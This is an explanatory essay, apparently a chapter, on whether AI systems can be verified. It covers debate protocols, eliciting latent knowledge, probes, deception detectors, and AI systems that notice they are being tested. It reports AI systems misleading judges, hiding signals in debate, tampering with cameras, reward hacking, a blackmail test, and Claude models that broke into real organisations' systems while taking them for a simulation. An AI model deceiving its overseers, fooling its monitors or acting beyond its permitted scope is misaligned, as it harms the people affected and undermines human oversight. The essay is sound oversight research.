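Some kinds of checking are impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program that gets a prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

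Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a safety checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and prints "attack" if Q stops. The new program prints "attack" exactly when Q stops, so the checker could tell us which programs stop, which Turing showed to be impossible. A similar argument works for any property that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

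The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. A program that just prints "hello" and stops will never print "attack", and the checker con-leche came with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Engineers can also build systems that are easy to reason about. For example, they could run any program behind a filter that deletes the word "attack", and the combined system would provably never print it.

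Gumbau Mezquita's preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI system infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in general whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. The preprint therefore concludes that certification can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

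The theorems are sound, but they concern checkers that must handle every possible system. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, although it might take impractically long. A company seeking to release a system has a particular one in mind and can choose its design.

Self-modification doesn't always rule out certification either. Suppose a system can install a new version of itself only with a machine-checked proof that the new version will never print "attack" and will keep the same rule. Its behaviour could keep changing indefinitely without it ever printing "attack". The preprint counts such restrictions as sacrificing generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "general" means.

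The preprint also says that any supervisor able to audit an AGI would have to be an AGI, which would need a supervisor of its own. That may be true of a supervisor who has to predict everything the system could do. But someone who checks individual answers can be much weaker than the system that produced them, as Freivalds' test shows.

The practical obstacles to proving an AI system safe are that nobody has a definition of safe behaviour exact enough to use in a proof, or knows how to prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters. These obstacles have little to do with Rice's theorem.

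### How AI debate is supposed to work

When a question has no exact definition, a person usually has to judge the answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could help by arguing with each other:

1. Someone asks a question, and two equally capable AI systems defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
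3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which answer is right.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

The hope behind AI debate is that honest debaters will usually win, because exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Each exchange narrows the dispute, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large piece of code, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as the first claims. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can quickly look up.

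Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. To see roughly how, suppose Alice says that White can force a win in chess. She picks White's moves and Bob picks Black's best replies, so the judge watches one game instead of examining all the possible ones.

The judge may need to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a long computation made of simple steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits (zeros or ones).

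### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

These results assume that Bob can find any error that exists. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this.

Suppose x is the product of two prime numbers with 300 digits each, and Alice falsely says that x is prime. A fast test tells both debaters that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of those claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again, about 300 times in all. (If x were 8,633, he could simply find 89.)

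Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't treat Bob's failure to find a flaw as a sign that Alice is right. But she can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too.

One way to avoid the problem is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. But this gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

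### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Bob say how likely each claim is, so that he no longer has to find the false one. In their prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice chooses a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
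4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns a larger reward the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she is right about the direction of the error. In the earlier rounds, before a person has judged anything, she is rewarded for predicting how Bob's latest probabilities will differ from his previous ones.

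Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a probability of 99% and still give her conclusion a probability of zero, because he is sure that one of the claims is false. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point. She therefore earns almost nothing, and hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

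The trouble is that a dishonest Bob could do the same to a sound argument. If all 100 claims were true, he could still give each one 99% and say that the conclusion was false, and he would again be off by only one point on each claim. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend too much on small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of being wrong

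When the conclusion needs all 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies show a benefit, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. So ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion.

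Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since a single bad step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proof checker Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

Their guarantee also requires an honest Alice to know the answers to the smaller claims in her argument and to be able to find at least one stable argument. If she can't find one, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about some of them. It also treats the person's judgement in the last round as correct.

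The amount of computing Bob has to do could also be a serious problem. In the proof, it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims Alice makes in each round. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

The paper's main theorem is about how to catch errors in complicated arguments. An earlier version of the theorem had an error because the paper defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and became co-authors.

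### A simpler debate with a stronger guarantee

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob doesn't give any probabilities. He first calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in her smaller claims. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of the claims at random for further debate, with odds set by the same calculation.

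Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because 66 of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. If the true number is less than half, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. If Bob checks one at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding a false one. The protocol doesn't let Alice rest her argument on only 50 papers, because a single false claim could then change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

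If the debate has three levels and ρ is 4 at each, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least:

¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64

Running 300 such debates would expose it more than 99% of the time. Judging every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000 claims.

This guarantee applies to every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only to obtain verdicts. The methods behind IP = PSPACE avoid this limit by using the formula that defines the question. To apply them here, one would need to "read the code" that produces human judgements.

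Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol assumes that human judgements are correct. This assumption matters more when debates are repeated. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently each time. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of the 300 debates about 95% of the time, so a single loss would no longer show that she was lying. The judge would have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose, which would take more debates.

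Some researchers want to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which the judge chooses points in a computation to inspect. The AI system reports what happened there, including any human judgements it used, and then has to prove that its report is consistent with the rest of the computation.

### Does debate help real judges?

Experiments have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories they had not read, while AI debaters quoted from the text. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of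 the benefit in the first experiment probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage, which is useful but different from checking a difficult argument.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in several earlier experiments did better with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Such a consultant is a weak baseline, because an ordinary AI system usually argues for the answer it has chosen.

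In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the AI system choose which solution to propose and defend. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, from 0 to 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

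| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. Their false-accept rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false-reject rate barely changed.

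Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to be confident about this explanation. Judges did just as well when they saw only the critic's opening statement, so the benefit came from a better checker's second opinion, and the back-and-forth made no measurable difference.

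Human judges benefited from debate in a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over them. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The five experiments produced 507 human judgements.

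Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started lower, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had guessed again at random.

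A weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But discussion could make judges' answers worse. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Results varied between individual AI judges. When the judges started with no mistaken beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

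Carro and colleagues also describe recent attempts to use debate in training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

### How judges go wrong

An AI system can become misleading without being told to deceive anyone. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained on human approval. The human judges in the study had only a few minutes to assess each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, so the judges accepted more wrong answers.

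Judges can also mislead themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, which is what most users of AI believe. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave them no overall advantage. A judge who accepted all the model's answers would have been right 75% of the time, so an oversight method has to beat that to be useful. In the second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

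Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 study, in which people working with an AI model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The good results may have come largely from participants using a simple strategy: answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

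Persuasive skill makes these problems more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that AI systems can make any falsehood convincing. In a debate, both sides would be equally skilled, so the effects of their skill might cancel out, but a judge who talks to only one system lacks this protection.

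A debate can change the judge's beliefs about matters outside the question, even when everyone tells the truth and the judge reaches the right verdict. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a drug works. The honest debater could choose, from many true and relevant studies, the ones that also make the manufacturer look trustworthy. The judge would be right about the drug but would also form an opinion of the company that nobody had checked.

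*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) presents a mathematical model of debate. A debater reports the probability of each step in a computation, and an opponent can object if a report is too far from the truth. The debater can therefore make each figure slightly too high or too low to send the judge information about something else. Each error is too small to affect the verdict, but the total information sent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

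Holland and colleagues measure this information in bits. Their proof doesn't show that a real judge would notice the information or change her mind because of it. They suggest having the opponent look for small errors that persist over several rounds, which would limit the effect but give the judge more work.

### Testing judges when nobody knows the answer

Like Maurice's calibration, these tests needed questions with known answers. Researchers created a gap in knowledge by recruiting people who didn't know the subject, choosing weaker models or hiding a text from the judge. But people most need help from AI systems on questions that nobody can answer yet.

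Questions with known answers may also be easier to judge. Somebody has already found evidence or an argument that convinced other people, and an honest debater can often repeat it. For an unanswered question, there may be no argument that a person can follow, or the only one may resemble Alice's argument about factors. If the fact that would settle the question doesn't show up in anything the judge can observe, even a perfect debate can't supply it.

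Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when there is an argument she can follow and 50% of the time when there isn't. She might score 90% on a test made up only of questions that have already been answered. If half of the new questions have no argument she can follow, her accuracy on them will be 70%, and she could not have predicted this drop from the test.

The gap in ability may also be larger in practice. In one of the successful pairings above, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6, which is only slightly newer. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their results will carry over to tasks no program can score.

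Researchers can reduce the problem but not remove it. They can record judges' verdicts on open questions and score them years later if answers arrive, although this again covers only the questions that somebody managed to answer. They can also plant deliberate mistakes among an AI system's new claims and measure what fraction the judge accepts, but the system's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

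Among AI systems that do research, current practice is far from even this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems, most of them built on language models, that carry out some or all steps of a research project. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or detailed logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For the other 62%, neither a judge who doubts a new result nor a debater trying to help her can repeat the run that produced it.

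## What can an overseer know when the AI influences the evidence?

A debate between AI systems is supposed to end with a fact that a person can check directly, such as which version of a software library is installed. This works only if neither system has affected what the person sees. An AI system that runs a building or a computer network may also control the cameras and logs that people use to check its work.

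### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. Suppose Sally is in charge of it. She can watch the room through a camera, but the locks and machinery are too complicated for her to operate, so an AI system does it:

1. The system considers many possible sequences of actions.
2. For each one, a part called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show.
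3. The system carries out a sequence whose forecast pictures people would rate highly.

Sally can't follow most of these sequences, so her rating depends on what the camera shows. A plan that stops a thief can look as good to her as one that leaves the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The system can find a plan that earns a high rating for the wrong reason just by searching through enough plans, without any wish to deceive her.

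The predictor could hardly forecast the false picture correctly unless its calculations accounted for the tampering. So the diamond's absence is a latent fact for Sally. The system contains the information, but her observations don't directly show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such information.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install several independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

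### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious solution is to add a part called the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. People train it on scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator uses the predictor's calculations to find out where the diamond is and reports that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that instead.

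| Scene | Diamond | Sally's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | There | "There" | "There" | "There" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after tampering too subtle to notice | Gone | "There" | "Gone" | "There" |

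Training rewards answers that match Sally's labels. In the first three scenes both reporters match them, so they get the same score, and Sally can't tell from it which one training has produced. Scenes like the fourth favour the human simulator, because it matches Sally's label even when she is fooled. If she labels 1,000 scenes and ten of them fool her, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990. She can't leave those ten out because she doesn't know which they are.

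When the scores are equal, the result depends on which solutions the training method tends to find first, much as Sally's odds of being in a perfect vat depend only on her prior odds. Christiano and colleagues argue that none of the several methods they consider for favouring the direct translator is sufficient. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so we can't infer from their argument how often it would fail in practice.

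Honest translation could also be difficult in itself. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, while Sally thinks in terms of "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag", and converting one into the other is easy enough. But a more advanced system might use concepts with no clear counterpart in ours, and then it is hard to say what an honest answer to Sally's question would be.

### How the vault differs from the vat

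If the false picture is perfect, watching the screen for longer doesn't change Sally's odds, just as looking again didn't help with the perfect vat. In other respects the two cases are quite different:

| | Brain in a vat | Vault with a false picture |
|---|---|---|
| What Sally is wrong about | Nearly everything outside her mind | One object in one room |
| Which evidence is affected | All her experience | The camera, and anything else the system can influence |
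| Cause | Whatever the sceptic stipulates | A search for plans that look good on camera |
| Cost of the deception | None that matters to the argument | Time, equipment and actions, which may leave traces |
| Other ways to check | None | She can send someone into the room |
| How often it happens | Nobody can measure it | People can stage thefts and count how many they miss |

Sally is more like Dretske's zoo visitor, who can't tell a zebra from a painted mule by looking but could climb into the pen and check for paint with a wet cloth.

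Suppose her odds are 9 to 1 that the diamond is in place, and she sends a jeweller to examine it. The jeweller accepts a real diamond 99% of the time and a fake 5% of the time. If the jeweller accepts this one, the new odds are:

9/1 × 0.99/0.05 ≈ 178/1

However, the 5% comes from tests on ordinary fakes. If the system's search favours plans that would pass both the camera check and the jeweller's inspection, any fake is likely to be one the jeweller is bad at spotting, and the true figure could be far higher. The jeweller's visit is most useful if the AI system can't influence it and didn't take it into account when choosing its plan.

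### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, the AI system's decisions and the reward it gets in training. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. If the trainers can't observe a fact, such as whether the diamond is there, no arrow runs directly from that fact to the reward.

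Here, a truthful answer is one that is true, and an honest answer is the one the system considers most probable. Suppose a football referee trusts a reliable linesman and repeats his mistaken call. The referee is honest but not truthful, because he lacks information. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks the linesman has taken a bribe, but his error is about why the linesman made the call.

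Suppose infallible video officials check every decision a referee makes, and he earns a bonus for each correct one. His best policy is to make the decision he thinks is most likely to be correct, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

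The result changes when the evaluator is fallible:

| Evaluator's feedback | What follows |
|---|---|
| Always correct | Honest answers earn the most reward |
| Wrong at random | Honest answers may still earn the most reward |
| Wrong during training in ways the system can learn to predict | Any system that always maximises its reward gives the answers the evaluator would believe |
| Correct throughout training, but wrong in some other situation | Training may produce an honest system, or one that gives the answers the evaluator would believe |

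The last row states the paper's main impossibility result. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such code.

The paper's title claims more than this theorem proves. The theorem shows that training *may* produce the wrong system if the method has no preference among systems that do equally well on the training data, but not how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction.

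The model makes Sally's problem easier in some ways. It assumes that she and the system divide the world into the same facts, so the difficulty about unfamiliar concepts doesn't arise. The theorem that honest answers are true and the result about predictable mistakes also assume that the system's answer affects nothing except its reward. That assumption fails if Sally uses the system's answers to decide where to point the camera.

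### What two sensors can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a different theory, which describes each observer by the situations it can't tell apart. Suppose there are four possibilities for what is on Sally's pedestal, including the diamond, a glass copy that is the same size but lighter, and a bag of sand that weighs the same as the diamond.

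| On the pedestal | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Looks right | Right weight |
| Glass copy | Looks right | Wrong weight |
| Bag of sand | Looks wrong | Right weight |
| Nothing | Looks wrong | Wrong weight |

The diamond and the glass copy look the same on camera, and the diamond and the bag of sand give the same reading on the scale. Any verdict based only on the camera must therefore be the same for the diamond and the glass copy, however clever the person or AI system interpreting the picture. With both sensors, an overseer can tell all four cases apart.

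A new sensor helps Sally tell more cases apart only if it distinguishes two cases that look the same on her existing sensors. A second camera with the same view adds nothing. Using several checkers who make the same mistakes creates a similar problem, though there the limit is how well they reason rather than what they can observe.

Now suppose the AI system controls the camera and can make it show anything. If there is a bag of sand on the pedestal, a false picture can convince Sally that the diamond is still there, since the scale already shows the right weight. If the pedestal is empty, a false picture can at most make her think there is a glass copy, so she still learns that the diamond is gone. In general, a system that controls one sensor can hide only the differences that all the other sensors miss.

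Sally could add a heat tester that the AI system can't influence. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass or sand, so a bag of sand with a false picture would look right and weigh the right amount but fail the heat test. None of the four possibilities gives that combination, so Sally would know something was wrong, even if she didn't know which sensor to distrust.

Mahran applies the same reasoning to AI systems that explain themselves. A log that the model can't alter is an independent sensor, but an explanation is not if the model writes both the answer and the explanation.

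The theory relies on several assumptions:

- Each observer responds only to what it perceives at that moment, and always responds in the same way to the same thing. It has no memory of earlier tests.
- Two situations are either distinguishable or not. Real sensors are noisy, and Mahran leaves it open how far the results extend to them.
- For the result about a controlled sensor, the other sensors keep giving true readings, and Sally compares all the readings with each other.

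The central claim is nearly true by definition, since a judge who always responds the same way to the same input can't respond differently to two cases that produce the same input. It is still useful for deciding which sensor to buy, but Sally can't use it to decide how confident to be. If thieves hardly ever leave glass copies, she can be nearly sure from the camera alone that the diamond is there, but that confidence comes from what she knows about thieves.

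Mahran also concludes that behaviour can show that an AI system has an ability, but failing a test doesn't show that it lacks one unless we assume that it is cooperating. A system that responds differently to two situations can tell them apart, but one that responds in the same way may either be unable to tell them apart or be treating them alike for some other reason. Using a more discerning evaluator can help, although that leads back to the regress of evaluators who need evaluating.

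### Reading beliefs from internal states

Perhaps Sally could look inside the system instead of asking it. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a reply. A probe is a simple program that learns to classify these activations. Researchers typically give a model statements they have labelled true or false, record its activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

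Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model judging whether conclusions followed from premises answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials and was right exactly half the time. A probe was right 89.8% of the time on the same trials. It also did well on wrong conclusions that used the same words as the right ones, so it was not just detecting particular words.

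These results show that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. But the researchers had to know the right answers to train and score the probes. A probe trained on Sally's labels has the same problem as the reporter, because it could learn to detect what Sally would think is true rather than what is true.

Researchers also disagree about what probes detect. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness carried over poorly from one set of questions to another. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that its probes carried over well, but warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. *Not One Belief* also trained a probe on a model's first answer and followed its reading through the rest of the conversation. The reading moved with the answer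 the model kept, which suggests the probe was detecting commitment to an answer at least as much as a belief about the facts.

Detecting deception is harder still. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with a deception probe. The probe caught 87% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If ten answers in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag about nine of them and about 100 honest ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. Even this estimate assumes that real deception resembles the examples in the experiment.

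Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone has suitable examples yet. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Other explanations often fit the same behaviour:

- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. A stick insect also misleads predators without intending to.
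- **Role-play.** Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, and a model may treat this as an instruction to play a character.
- **Changed belief.** A prompt can sometimes alter what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may still be honest.

Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations for a behaviour by changing the situation. If a dog whines at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, it will probably keep whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it is trying to make its owner believe something, it might change tactics. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments with AI systems. They also consider other remedies, such as reading a model's written reasoning or deliberately training models to deceive, and conclude that none is enough alone.

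Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. One of these oracles revealed a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at but never say. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make an oracle miss particular concepts. An oracle's failure to detect a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

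*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by using two copies of a model. The first writes an explanation of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained models' reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

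An explanation can be false even when it allows accurate reconstruction, and some explanations mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, so the researchers looked for other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the explanation seems to describe something the model was using.

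In another test, automated investigators had to discover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internal states. The tool helped, but the investigators still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and it was possible to score their answers only because the researchers had planted the motive.

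### Can an AI system tell whether it is being tested?

An AI system can also be unsure what its evidence shows. It may receive only text, and developers design tests to look like real use. If a test and a real task present exactly the same text, the model can't tell them apart from the text alone, just as Sally can't tell a perfect false picture from a real one.

A model might behave differently when it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. In some runs, Claude neither blackmailed him nor mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations still described the scenario as seeming constructed. A good result in such a run is weaker evidence of what Claude would do in a real situation.

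Anthropic measured how often these explanations showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested:

| Setting | Signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| Test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, Claude never stated its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check measurements of unstated suspicion against ground truth, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. Their indirect evidence is that signs of suspicion are more common in tests than in real use, and become less common when researchers make a test more realistic. This suggests that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but the figures could be too high or too low. They also don't show how accurately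 Claude can distinguish tests from real use, because the tests and the real conversations involved different tasks.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models.

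| Model | What it took its setting to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | At first a simulation. It eventually recognised that the company was real, but in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued, and its harmful software ran on 15 real systems |
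| Internal research model (one run) | A simulation, until it noticed that its target had no connection to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation for two poor reasons. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, though these were genuine. It also took the machines' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment, but a real machine in 2026 would show the same date, so the date wasn't evidence of a simulation. Anthropic says the model never reconsidered, and that its behaviour fell short of ideal whatever it believed.

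Unlike a brain in a perfect vat, these models had evidence against their false belief, which came from a particular sentence in a prompt. At least one of them noticed that evidence and acted on it. Only the most recent of the three models stopped, which might mean that newer models handle such situations better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

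Realistic tests make this problem harder. A test is more informative if the model can't distinguish it from real use, but then the model also can't tell when its actions will affect real people. Anthropic points out that a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one, because security exercises often include realistic details for good reasons. It thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were part of the exercise. With such a list, the model would not have needed to work out whether its surroundings were real.

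## How should people act on AI claims they can only partly verify?

Sally's car has started to rattle. An AI system analyses a recording and tells her the cause is a loose heat shield, which she can safely ignore. She can't check this herself and the system could be wrong, but she still has to decide whether to take the car to a garage.

### How sure is sure enough?

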